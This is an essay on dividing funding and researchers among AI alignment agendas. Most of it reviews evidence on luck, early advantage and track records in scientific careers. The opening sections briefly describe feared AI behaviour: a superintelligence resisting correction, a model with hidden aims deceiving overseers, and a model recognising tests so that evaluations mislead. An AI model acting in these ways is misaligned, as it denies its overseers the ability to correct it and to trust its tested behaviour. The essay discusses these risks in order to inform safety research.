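# Luck, starting position and how to spread effort across AI alignment research agendas

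## Alignment agendas and the problem of dividing effort among them

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers are working on dozens of separate agendas. Nobody knows which will succeed, and there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so how to divide people and money among them has become a separate question.

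Alignment is difficult because developers train a modern AI system on examples and reward the outputs they like, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They rely on good behaviour carrying over to situations that the examples did not cover, and sometimes it doesn't. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gave an example in a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind had a chatbot called Sparrow that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After the team trained it on poetry too, Sparrow still avoided racism in its factual answers but wrote horribly racist poems.

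A chatbot's bad poems do limited harm, but many researchers in the field worry about the same kind of failure in a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. They fear it might gather resources and resist correction to pursue a goal nobody intended.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings of "alignment". A system may count as aligned because it does the tasks people give it, because its use does not create or worsen harmful social trends, or because it does not steer the world towards outcomes people would want to prevent, with an AI takeover as the extreme case. These goals can conflict, so two funders who both spend on "alignment" can partly undo each other's work. For example, training a model to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable, but a researcher who fears takeover may object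 because a more competent model with hidden aims is also better at deceiving its overseers.

### Five agendas and their assumptions

An agenda is a sustained line of research with its own assumptions about what will make AI systems safe. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, Arb Research's broad survey of public work in the year to November 2025, distinguishes about seventy. Arb Research explains in its *Methodology* that a body of work can count as an agenda because of similar methods, similar aims or a shared circle of leaders and collaborators. The largest agenda, "iterative alignment", has no leader. It is the everyday work of the AI companies' training teams, who adjust a model's outputs until it behaves as they want. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on it and lists its assumptions, including that training a model towards wanted behaviour also steers it away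 from unwanted behaviour.

Five others show how much the assumptions differ:

- Interpretability researchers take a trained model apart to find out which internal computations produce its behaviour, so that they can predict what it will do in new situations or catch deception that its answers hide. The work depends on those computations coming apart into pieces that people can understand, with the dangerous ones among them.
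- Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for people to check alone, for instance by having two models debate before a human judge. Debate depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones when both debaters are strong.
- Learning theory is the study of how training shapes what a model does outside its training examples; the aim in UK AISI's *Learning Theory* is to measure the main factors and turn them into controls. It depends on regularities in today's networks, or in simplified mathematical versions of them, still holding for much more capable ones.
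- Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon. They depend on behaviour under test matching behaviour in use, and a model that recognises a test could break that link.
- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on agency, optimisation and decision-making, which its researchers hope will lead to designs that stay safe even when a system modifies itself. It depends on future AI systems resembling the theory's idealised agents, and on the theory arriving before the systems do.

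The survey is rough. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry, admit that they are not specialists in most of the agendas, and mostly caught work that was far enough along to become a paper. A commenter from AE Studio, one of the groups covered, reported that the survey listed the group's outputs under invented titles. These flaws have little effect on the survey's outline of the field but are a real problem for anyone comparing agendas in detail.

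Some of these assumptions are already in doubt. Irving recalls that at OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. She found and fixed flaws in the rules, but she could not stop a dishonest debater from winning with a long, complicated argument containing an error that the honest debater could not find. Irving says there is still no good solution, and he expects other forms of scalable oversight to have the same problem. Evaluations are limited in a different way, because they can find failures but cannot show that a whole class of failures is absent. The founders of RESI, a new institute for safe-by-design AI, use this limit to argue for their own approach. Neither problem is evidence against interpretability or agent foundations, which is one reason to fund agendas that would not all fail together.

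### Who divides the effort

Nobody is in charge of dividing effort among alignment agendas, so the current division is the sum of many separate decisions. The survey's 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, began with the complaint that nobody can optimise an allocation without knowing the current one, and that the field had no common knowledge of what everyone was doing or had abandoned.

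Philanthropists make some of the decisions about how to divide effort among agendas. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the biggest funder, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest. Its work includes writing up possible areas by importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress an extra unit of work on a problem brings), according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a description from MATS, which trains alignment researchers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that the funder's staff have begun to rely less on incoming applications and more on seeking out people to fill gaps the funder has identified.

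Governments also pay for research. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* pools money from several governments, companies and foundations. In its first round, UK AISI received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. It assessed every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. More than a hundred contributors from thirteen countries drew up *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), partly in the hope of informing research funding.

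AI companies decide what their own safety staff work on, though less firmly than outsiders might expect. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of his researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". OpenAI also contributes to the Alignment Project because, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and beneficial by itself.

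Researchers choose their own problems more than any funder's plan suggests, and Irving thinks many of them choose badly. He describes a safety researcher at a company who reasons, "I am the only one pursuing this agenda, so I should stay". Irving argues that colleagues would take over some of the work if this person left, and that the same person would add more in a government or a nonprofit. His argument rests on diminishing returns, meaning that each additional researcher in one place adds less than the one before. The argument is reasonable, though Irving has a possible conflict of interest because he now helps to run a nonprofit that is hiring.

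### Three premises

A funder with perfect knowledge would send each new researcher to the agenda where one more person lowers risk the most, and would stop reassigning people once no move lowers it further. Three premises about research, if true, make this procedure impossible or at least change the allocation it produces.

Luck may play a large part in research success. Of two equally able people, one may pick a problem that turns out to be solvable while the other does not. Suppose, for illustration, that luck accounts for 80% of the variation in results and lasting differences between people account for the other 20%, on a scale where results form a bell curve. If a researcher's only known result is far above average, their next result should be expected to be only a fifth as far above average. With ten known results, the next should be expected to be about 70% as far above average as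 the mean of those ten. A funder who thinks luck matters this much should back many people, give each of them several attempts, and read little into a single success or failure. If luck matters little, the funder should find the people who have succeeded and give them most of the money.

People making actual plans often assume the second view without arguing for it. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and others founded in 2026 to pursue several alignment agendas at once, points out that some sciences reward early success by putting professors in charge of larger labs. Its founders want a similar benefit from good "research taste". This works to the extent that early success reveals taste, but it also gives larger labs to researchers who were just lucky.

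Another premise is that a researcher's early position, including their mentor, institution, funding and first problem, affects how well their later work goes. If so, a funder gets more from money spent near the start of careers, and should expect a strong record to reflect a strong start as well as ability. The best response depends on the mechanism. If good mentors teach people to do better research, the remedy is to create more places with good mentors. If an early success mainly attracts money and attention that lead to further successes, the funder should look for able people who missed out. If early position hardly matters, the funder can wait, because people who start badly will catch up and their ability will become clear.

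Research agendas also have different starting positions. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes some fields in far more detail than others. The institute warns readers not to take this as a sign of importance, because much of the difference reflects what its staff and collaborators had worked on so far. Even so, applicants find it easier to write a proposal where the questions are already laid out. Resolution's founders raise a similar worry about people. They do not plan to take on researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and they concede that recruiting experienced researchers may reduce opportunities for those who need it.

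The remaining premise is that productive directions are hard to identify beforehand. Resolution's founders say they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself, and Irving told 80,000 Hours that the companies do not know what will work either. People who stake an organisation on a portfolio have an obvious interest in saying so, but experts do disagree at a very basic level. In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field. In *Transcript*, gustaf (2026) records Yudkowsky's view that aligning a superintelligence is more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions, and that Irving signalled strong disagreement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, include dividing resources between research directions among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so a panel of experts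 could agree and still be wrong.

If the premise is true, a funder should spread money over more agendas than seem promising today, pay for cheap early tests, and keep funding small agendas in case they are needed. Otherwise, this is a waste, and the money should go to the best agendas until diminishing returns make the next ones equally attractive. The companies act more as if the premise were false. Resolution's founders complain that most company safety research has "collapsed into too few total bets", nearly all of them experimental. Irving thinks this is because decades of machine learning have taught the companies that experiments work, and he allows that they may be right.

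Either premise could be true without the other. Luck affects how to choose people, and the difficulty of identifying good directions affects how to choose agendas. A funder who accepted only the premise about luck might put many researchers on one agenda, while a funder who accepted only the premise about directions might pick a few excellent people and have each work on a different agenda.

### Citations and reduced risk

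Most of the evidence on luck and early position comes from studies of science in general, where a work's impact usually means the number of later papers that cite it. In alignment, impact means the reduction in risk. Nobody can measure that directly because, as Bowkis and colleagues explain, researchers cannot put a very capable AI system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They have to study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the system they care about.

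Citation counts are an even less direct measure of an agenda's value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) starts from four influential alignment papers, each with more than 1,000 citations. All four are about training models on human feedback or turning them into helpful assistants. They are important papers, and three of them also describe how to build a usable language assistant, which gives many people a reason to cite those three. Citation counts don't measure whether the methods will still work on a system whose outputs people can no longer judge.

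Valuable work can also earn few citations. Barnes's discovery about debate may have prevented years of misplaced confidence, but a result that closes off a direction gives later authors less to build on. Work that a company uses but never publishes earns no citations. Research can also raise risk, as the dispute over invented facts shows, but a citation count cannot go below zero to reflect this.

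Still, citations carry some information about risk reduction, because a method has to be used to reduce risk, and citations are a sign that other researchers found something worth using. But citation data alone cannot show whether luck matters more or less for reducing risk than it does for citations. It could matter less, because part of the luck in citations is luck in getting noticed, which has nothing to do with whether a method is sound. It could also matter more, if nearly all the value lies in one or two agendas whose assumptions happen to hold.

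### A possible deadline

Most sciences can be wrong for a long time and still recover. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Bowkis and colleagues note that it took the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 to change their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to recover, because the mistake that matters most is to judge a dangerous system safe and release it, and the harm could come before anyone finds the error.

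They may also have little time. Irving's most likely scenario is that superintelligence arrives within two or three years, though he says it could take ten. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety grantmaking writes that transformative AI may come within the next few years, but is uncertain about the timing and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes much longer. One team there plans for early arrival, while the others hedge across different dates.

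A deadline changes what follows from each premise. Luck evens out over many attempts, but a short period allows only a few. Resolution's founders make the same point about ideas, arguing that if separate groups compare notes every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have only a handful of exchanges. Funding mentorship for beginners helps only if they have time to become good researchers. An agenda that needs fifteen years could be the soundest of the seventy and still contribute nothing, unless governments or companies slow AI development enough for researchers to complete it.

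## How much of research success is luck

Researchers who study scientific careers estimate the role of luck by comparing the variation in success among one person's papers to the variation between people. Lasting ability cannot explain why one of a scientist's papers is cited hundreds of times and another is never cited, but luck with single papers is a poor explanation if one scientist's work does better than another's for decades.

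### When the best paper arrives

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, followed 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals over at least twenty years. They found that a physicist's most-cited paper, counting citations in each paper's first ten years, was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. They call this the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn published his prizewinning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

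People tend to publish their most cited paper in the years when they publish most, because those years contain more chances to write it. Most of the physicists published theirs within twenty years of starting. To test whether this was because creativity fades, Sinatra and colleagues shuffled each person's citation counts among that person's papers and left the publication dates alone. The shuffled careers peaked at the same time as the real ones.

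The rule has exceptions. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) confirms it in every sample but one, a group of academics whose careers were lined up by the year they got tenure. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) replaces citations with a disruption score, which is high when later papers cite a work more than they cite the older papers it built on, and finds that the timing of a scientist's most disruptive paper is not entirely random. This could matter in alignment, where starting a new agenda may be worth more than adding a popular paper to an old one.

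The random-impact rule, that a paper's place in a career doesn't predict its success, is also weaker evidence for luck than it first appears. It doesn't describe how much the success of one person's papers varies, or how much people differ from each other. For example, a scientist whose papers all received between 99 and 101 citations, in random order, would fit the rule perfectly.

### The Q-model

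Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which all physicists draw their papers' citation counts from the same pool, so that one career can beat another only by containing more papers. It failed, because physicists with equal output had very different records. They then gave each physicist a personal multiplier:

S = Q × p

S is the impact of a paper, measured in citations. Each person has a Q that stays the same throughout their career, while p is drawn at random for each paper from a distribution that everyone shares. If two physicists both draw a p of 10, the one with a Q of 3 gets 30 citations and the one with a Q of 1 gets 10.

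Q depends on the average of the logarithms of a person's citation counts, so a single highly cited paper barely changes it. Q was also stable over a career. The team estimated it separately from the earlier and later halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least fifty papers, and in 95% of cases the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. But Q differed greatly between people. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 would have to write about 100 papers before the best could be expected to reach 30 citations, while the best of 100 papers by a physicist with a Q of 10 would be expected to reach about 250.

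Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log S = log Q + log p

Since p is independent of Q in this model, the variances (a standard measure of spread) add up too: var(log S) = var(log Q) + var(log p). Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, use this to define a randomness index:

R = var(log p) / var(log S)

If R were 0, all of a person's papers would do equally well, and if R were 1, people would not differ and only luck would matter.

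Calling p "luck" is a simplification, because p covers everything that changes from one paper to the next, including the choice of problem, the co-authors and the effort. A researcher who spends three years on one paper and three weeks on another will seem to have been lucky with the first. Good fortune that lasts, such as a permanent job at a famous university, counts towards Q instead. Strictly, R measures how inconsistent people's results are, and luck is only part of the reason.

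### Estimates of R

Janosov and colleagues estimated R for 28 creative fields, using the careers of 1,204,688 scientists in fourteen disciplines along with those of film-makers, musicians and authors. For films and books they counted ratings, and for songs they counted plays. R was above 0.5 in every field, so success varied more among one person's works than between people. It ranged only from 0.507 for classical and hip-hop musicians to 0.555 for space science and astronomy. Theoretical computer science had the lowest R of the sciences, at 0.517.

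This narrow range makes R look more certain than it is. The variances in the 2019 paper imply an R of about 0.54 for physics, while those in the 2016 paper, 0.93 for log p and 0.21 for log Q, imply about 0.82, even though Sinatra worked on both papers. This may be partly because the 2016 sample included only people with careers of at least twenty years, who should differ less in Q. But the variance of log p was also twice as large in the 2016 paper, and career length doesn't explain that. The safest reading is that between half and four-fifths of the variation in log citations comes from differences among papers by the same person.

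Janosov and colleagues also tested whether a person's place in a network of collaborators predicts when their biggest hit will come, using data on film directors, pop musicians and mathematicians. Some people became well connected before their biggest hit and others afterwards, and the two groups had similar values of Q. The lag between the peak in connections and the peak in impact looked much as it did in shuffled careers, so they concluded that the network did not help to predict the hit. However, in one of the three fields the difference from shuffled careers was statistically significant. The result also concerns only timing, so it doesn't show that collaborators have no effect on how good the work is.

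### How much one paper says about its author

R is 0.517 for theoretical computer science. If log citations are scaled to have a variance of 1, luck has a variance of 0.517 and log Q has a variance of 0.483, so one standard deviation of log Q is √0.483, or 0.695.

A researcher one standard deviation above average is better than about 84% of the field, and their papers lead an average researcher's by 0.695 on average. Luck affects each paper separately, so the gap between one paper from each researcher has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.517), or about 1.02. About 25% of the time, luck outweighs the lead and the average researcher's paper comes out ahead.

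More papers help because luck averages out. The average of n papers still contains all of the variance in log Q, 1 − R, but only R/n of the variance from luck. The reliability of a track record is the share of the variation in people's averages that reflects lasting differences between them:

reliability = n(1 − R) / (n(1 − R) + R)

It is also the fraction of a researcher's lead over the average that one should expect to see again in the next paper.

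| Papers | Reliability if R = 0.517 (theoretical computer science) | Reliability if R = 0.816 (physics, 2016 variances) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

With the lower R, five papers are enough to tell people apart fairly well. With the higher one it takes about twenty.

These figures are for the logarithm of citations, where going from 10 to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 1,000. For total impact, the raw counts matter more, and a few papers dominate them. If the Q-model is right, lasting differences between people explain 48% of the variance in log citations in theoretical computer science but only about 38% of the variance in raw citations. Those differences still matter a great deal, since a researcher who is one standard deviation better can expect about 1.9 times as many citations for every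 paper.

### Hot streaks

The reliability formula assumes that each paper is an independent draw, but real papers aren't independent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, studied 20,040 scientists and confirmed that a scientist's biggest hit could come at any point in their career. But a scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to appear back to back as they would be by chance.

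The explanation that fits best is a hot streak, a period when a person's typical impact rises and then falls back. About 90% of the scientists had at least one, and most of those had only one. Streaks typically lasted 3.7 years and began at a random point in the career, which is why the timing of a scientist's best paper looks random too. Scientists did not publish more papers than usual during a streak. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) finds the same clustering in a different database of publications.

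Because of hot streaks, five good papers from the same three years are weaker evidence than the 0.82 in the table suggests. They show how well the researcher did during the streak, and the researcher's long-run level may be lower. But a funder who wants results soon has a reason to back somebody whose streak has just begun, if it is possible to tell.

In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) measured how widely people's topics varied before and during their hot streaks. Scientists were 19% more likely than the baseline to start a streak when they went from trying varied topics to focusing on a few. Either phase without the other went with fewer streaks than expected. Fenn worked on many topics before he concentrated on electrospray ionization, the method that won him the prize. This doesn't prove that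 the sequence causes success, since people who stumble on something good have an obvious reason to drop everything else.

### Open-source careers

Most of this evidence comes from citations and from a small circle of researchers who often work together. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) provide a test that relies on neither in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*. They studied people who publish software packages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and measured a project's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it within five years. They registered their analysis in advance, explored data from half of the contributors and then repeated the analysis on the other half.

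The timing of the biggest hit was again close to random. On average, it came 54.8% of the way through a contributor's list of projects, compared with 56.2% if every project were equally likely to be the biggest hit. (The expected figure is above 50% because, for instance, the middle project of five is the third, which counts as 60% of the way through.) Ibrahim and Zaki think earlier projects may do slightly better because they have less competition for attention.

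A stable personal factor explained about 25% of the variance in impact. That would correspond to an R of about 0.75, although some of the remaining 75% is momentum rather than luck. One success lifts the next few projects, and then the effect wears off. Momentum's share is unclear because the data have a gap between 2020 and 2022. Ibrahim and Zaki filled the gap with estimates that make success look smoother than it was, and without those estimates momentum's share falls sharply.

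They also checked reliability without assuming anything about how luck works, by randomly splitting each contributor's projects into two halves and comparing the averages. The correlation was 0.29 among people with at least three projects and 0.53 among those with at least ten, so short records were again unreliable.

AI coding tools might have changed the balance between luck and lasting advantage. Ibrahim and Zaki compared the same people before and after the release of ChatGPT and found no change beyond what would normally happen as people get further into their careers. Their estimate is too imprecise to exclude a moderate effect. The comparison also covers only projects started by September 2023, when the tools were much weaker, because it requires two years of follow-up and the data end in September 2025.

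### Does Q measure ability?

A stable Q shows that something about a person's results lasts, but not what it is. Sinatra and colleagues concede that they do not know how Q depends on education or institution, and that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected such things. A physicist who spends forty years at a leading university could have a high, stable Q because good students keep arriving and other people notice anything published there. The career data cannot separate these advantages from ability.

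Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, argues that Q is closer to a talent for marketing. Using figures read off the graphs in the 2016 paper, Simkin estimates that the sample of about 2,900 physicists included 25 Nobel laureates, and that only five of them were among the 25 physicists with the highest Q. A random choice of 25 physicists would include about 0.2 laureates on average, so the high-Q group had more than twenty times as many as expected, though the correlation between the two groups is only 0.19. These figures show that Q is a poor way to pick out individual prizewinners, but also that it isn't just marketing. Much of Simkin's other evidence concerns poems, novels and wine, where judging quality is a different problem.

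*The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or Abel* (2021) takes a more moderate view, treating Q as the product of true achievement and a factor unrelated to it. Citations in mathematics show why both may be needed. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) found only six of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not on it. Yet 27% of the winners made the list, compared with under 1% of all mathematicians.

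A more serious objection in the same paper is that differences in Q could arise without any differences in ability. Simkin infers from the spread of identical misprints between reference lists that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. Simkin simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. In every round, scientists mostly copied citations from the round before, and they copied more readily when the cited author already had many citations. Authors citing their own papers made up 10% of citations. In over half of the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If every paper had the same chance of being among those 25, this would happen about 0.2% of the time.

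So a form of cumulative advantage can let a few people dominate the citations without being better than anyone else. But the simulation doesn't show that this happens in real science. The best evidence for the Q-model is that a scientist's Q stays stable from early papers to late ones, and the simulation can't test this because all of its scientists publish all their papers at the start. Simkin also found an error in one of the 2016 paper's graphs that exaggerated how badly the model without Q fits, but the Q-model still fitted better after the correction.

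The dispute matters more to a funder of alignment research than to someone who only wants to forecast citations. If Q comes from copying or from working at a famous institution, a high-Q researcher will keep getting cited but will not necessarily do more to reduce risk.

### The "Talent vs Luck" simulation

Luck plays a far larger role in the much-publicised simulation in *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018). It has 1,000 imaginary people, with talents between 0 and 1 that cluster around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each person starts with 10 units of capital, which represents success, and works for forty years, simulated in six-month steps. Lucky and unlucky events move around at random. An unlucky event halves a person's capital, while a lucky one doubles it with a probability equal to the person's talent.

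In one typical run, the most successful person had a talent of 0.61, barely above average, and finished with 2,560 units, while the most talented, at 0.89, finished with less than one unit. Over a hundred runs, people with a talent above 0.8 came first only 3% of the time, but they made up only about 2% of the population.

The simulation's result depends on the chosen parameters. *A Critical Response*, an online critique, estimates that someone at the 95th percentile of talent has a 6.1% chance of doubling their capital in any step, against 3.4% for someone at the 5th percentile. Those figures imply that a person meets about six lucky events in a career. An extra standard deviation of talent therefore brings about 0.6 more doublings, while chance differences in the number of good and bad events typically shift the total by about three. On this rough calculation, luck accounts for around 96%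 of the variance in log success, well above the 50% to 80% in real careers. The simulation shows that luck can produce great inequality among people of similar talent, but it is not evidence of how much luck matters in science.

Pluchino and colleagues also used the simulation to compare ways of funding research. Without funding, 32% of talented people finished with more than their original 10 units. When everyone received one unit every five years, 69% did. Giving five units to a randomly chosen quarter of the population every five years raised the figure to 68%, but giving the same amount to the most successful quarter raised it only to 41%. This ranking largely follows from the measure of success, because most of the top quarter already have more than 10 units and funding them can hardly increase the number of people above that line. A funder who cared about the total value of discoveries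 would need a different measure and might get a different answer.

*On the origins of extreme wealth inequality in the Talent vs Luck* (Challet, Pluchino and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by the model's creators, makes the sounder point that when a selective test admits only people of very high and very similar talent, luck must decide most of the differences in their success. This is also true in the Q-model. If selection halved the variance of log Q in theoretical computer science, R would rise from 0.517 to 0.68.

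### Judging an alignment researcher by one result

None of these studies covers alignment researchers, so a funder has to use figures from other fields. If the funder knows a researcher only from one paper that was well above the field's average, the table's first row suggests that the funder should expect the next paper to be about a fifth to a half as far above average. Fellowships and research programmes that have already selected people carefully should lean towards the lower figure, since their researchers probably differ less from one another.

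Even these estimates are too generous, because people become known for their best work and the funder didn't choose the paper at random. With an R of 0.517, a researcher of exactly average Q who writes ten papers can expect the best of them to beat about 87% of the papers in the field. A funder who sees only that paper will mistake an average researcher for a very good one. It helps to ask for everything the person has worked on, including failed and unpublished projects. Ibrahim and Zaki similarly advise employers who read programmers' profiles to look for consistency across many works rather than the size or date of one hit.

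If the value of alignment research, measured by risk reduction, varies more widely than citations do, a single outcome is weaker evidence of a researcher's ability. For example, if R stayed the same but the spread on the log scale doubled, lasting differences between people would explain only about 14% of the variance in value, compared with 38% for citations. Yet choosing the better researcher would matter more, because someone one standard deviation better would produce about 3.7 times as much value on average, up from 1.9 times. A funder would then have good reason to look for able researchers but would be unlikely to recognise them from one success.

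A well-known result is still a good reason to fund a researcher's next project, especially if the result is recent and could be part of a hot streak, but it is not a good reason to give that person a large team for ten years or to reject someone who hasn't had a hit yet. In theoretical computer science, about one in six papers by a researcher one standard deviation better than average does worse than the field's typical paper.

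## How a researcher's early position affects later work

A scientist whose papers do well for decades may be unusually able, or may have had an early advantage that lasted. A first grant pays for assistants, the assistants help produce papers, and the papers help win the next grant. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have plenty are given more.

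### The urn model

Pólya's urn is a mathematical model that starts with one red ball and one blue ball in an urn. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. The colours can stand for two equally able researchers and each draw for a grant. Winning one grant then makes a researcher more likely to win the next, even though the winner is no better than the other.

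Suppose two researchers compete for a series of grants, and each grant improves the winner's chance of getting the next. We can model this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball, one for each researcher. Each draw awards a grant, and the drawn ball goes back with another of the same colour. The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, because after a red first draw, two of the three balls are red. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Every possible split remains equally likely however many draws there are, so after 100 draws, red is as likely to have been drawn every time as exactly 50 times. Red's share eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time, one researcher ends up with more than three-quarters of the grants, and anyone who saw only the totals would think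 this person was much better.

Starting with ten balls of each colour changes the result. The first draw now moves the winner's share from 50% to 52%, where before it moved to 67%. If the urn starts with k balls of each colour, the standard deviation of the final share is

1 / (2√(2k + 1))

This is 29 percentage points when k is 1 and 11 when k is 10. With ten of each, one researcher gets more than three-quarters of the grants less than 2% of the time.

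The urn can also represent a real difference in ability. Suppose red stands for the better researcher and starts with 60% of the balls. Red ends up ahead 69% of the time if the urn starts with three red balls and two blue, and 92% of the time if it starts with thirty red and twenty blue.

The starting balls represent the support that people get before anyone counts their successes. A funder who wants to treat success as evidence of merit has to give a lot of this support relative to the reward for each early win. If every win added ten balls, starting with ten of each would be no better than starting with one of each and adding one ball per win. The funder can therefore also make early wins count for less, for instance by hiding applicants' past grants from reviewers. The urn model suggests that even twenty papers are a fair test of ability only if the researchers had similar support while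 writing them, though it doesn't show how many dollars or years of support a ball represents.

Researchers differ in ability. In *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025) accept that past winners of funding should therefore win somewhat more often even in a fair system, but they suspect the actual advantage is larger. Measuring the excess requires comparing equally able researchers who differed only in whether they won.

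### Narrow winners and narrow losers

In a near-miss comparison, researchers compare applicants who scored just above a funding cut-off with applicants who scored just below it. Reviewers' scores are too imprecise to separate these people reliably, so the two groups should be alike except for the grant. Any later difference between them is probably due to the grant.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used this design on the main Dutch programme for young scientists. People with recent PhDs competed for a grant of €250,000, and everyone ranked above a strict line received one. They compared winners one or two places above the line with losers one or two places below it. Not counting the first grant, the narrow winners received more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers over the next eight years, a difference of about €180,000. By 2018,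 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, against 19% of the narrow losers.

Better research doesn't seem to explain the gap. The narrow winners had no clear lead in publications or citations before or after the decision. But only 40% of the narrow losers applied for the programme's mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. The losers were no more likely to have left academia or the country, so departures don't explain why fewer of them applied. Overall, 10% of the narrow losers won the mid-career grant, compared with 26% of the narrow winners.

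These figures imply that, among those who applied, about 25% of the narrow losers won, against 44% of the narrow winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won. Giving up therefore accounts for 30% to 50% of the gap, depending on which group's success rate one uses. The rest may have arisen because the earlier grant impressed reviewers or gave the winners time and resources to write better proposals.

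*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a replication with 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America, found a smaller effect. Of the early winners, 26% later won another grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of early losers. Among applicants near the funding cut-off, the figures were 20% and 18%, so most of the raw gap came from differences between the winners and losers themselves. A statistical model of all the applicants suggests that the effect arose mainly because winners were more likely to apply again. An average applicant had a 36% chance of applying again within five years of winning and a 29% chance within five years of losing. Reviewers showed no consistent preference for past winners.

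The replication is weaker evidence than the Dutch comparison because most of the six funders had no strict cut-off. It also tracks each researcher's applications to only one funder, so it can't distinguish rejected researchers who found money elsewhere from those who gave up. Still, the Dutch result is probably near the high end of what a funder elsewhere should expect.

Neither comparison shows that early grants improve the average winner's research, and British data show broadly the same. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied 814 finalists for the UK Medical Research Council's early-career awards and adjusted for age, publications and other differences between winners and losers. The winners later brought in more research money but had no more publications or citations. Among women, winners were cited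 more than losers. Some of the women interviewed praised the awards' protected time and maternity policies, which may have helped. But finding a significant effect for women but not for men doesn't by itself show that the effect differs between them.

### Does rejection make researchers better?

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) seems to contradict cumulative advantage. It studied junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for US National Institutes of Health (NIH) research grants averaging $1.3 million. Before the decision, the 561 narrow winners and 623 near-miss applicants were alike on all eleven characteristics the researchers checked, including past publications and institutional reputation.

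A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. But among those who stayed, 16.1% of the near-miss applicants' papers in the first five years were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The near-miss applicants published about as many papers per person as the winners, despite receiving $290,000 less from the NIH over those years.

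The departure of weaker researchers after rejection does not fully explain the near-miss group's later advantage. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by removing people from the winners' side until the same share of each group remained. They removed those with the most papers and the fewest hits, which raised the winners' hit rate as far as possible. The near-miss group still did better, though by a smaller margin. Changes in research direction, collaborators and institution did not explain the gap either. The team concluded that rejection itself probably improved the people who persevered, perhaps because they learned from it or worked harder.

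This test can fail, despite looking very cautious, if rejected applicants stay only when their work is going well, while winners stay or leave regardless. Suppose each group has 100 people whose later success is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The best 60 rejected applicants stay, and their average is 70. Among the winners, a random 72 stay, with an average of about 50. Removing the worst 12 raises that average to only about 58. The rejected group then scores about 12 points higher, even though rejection did not improve anyone's work.

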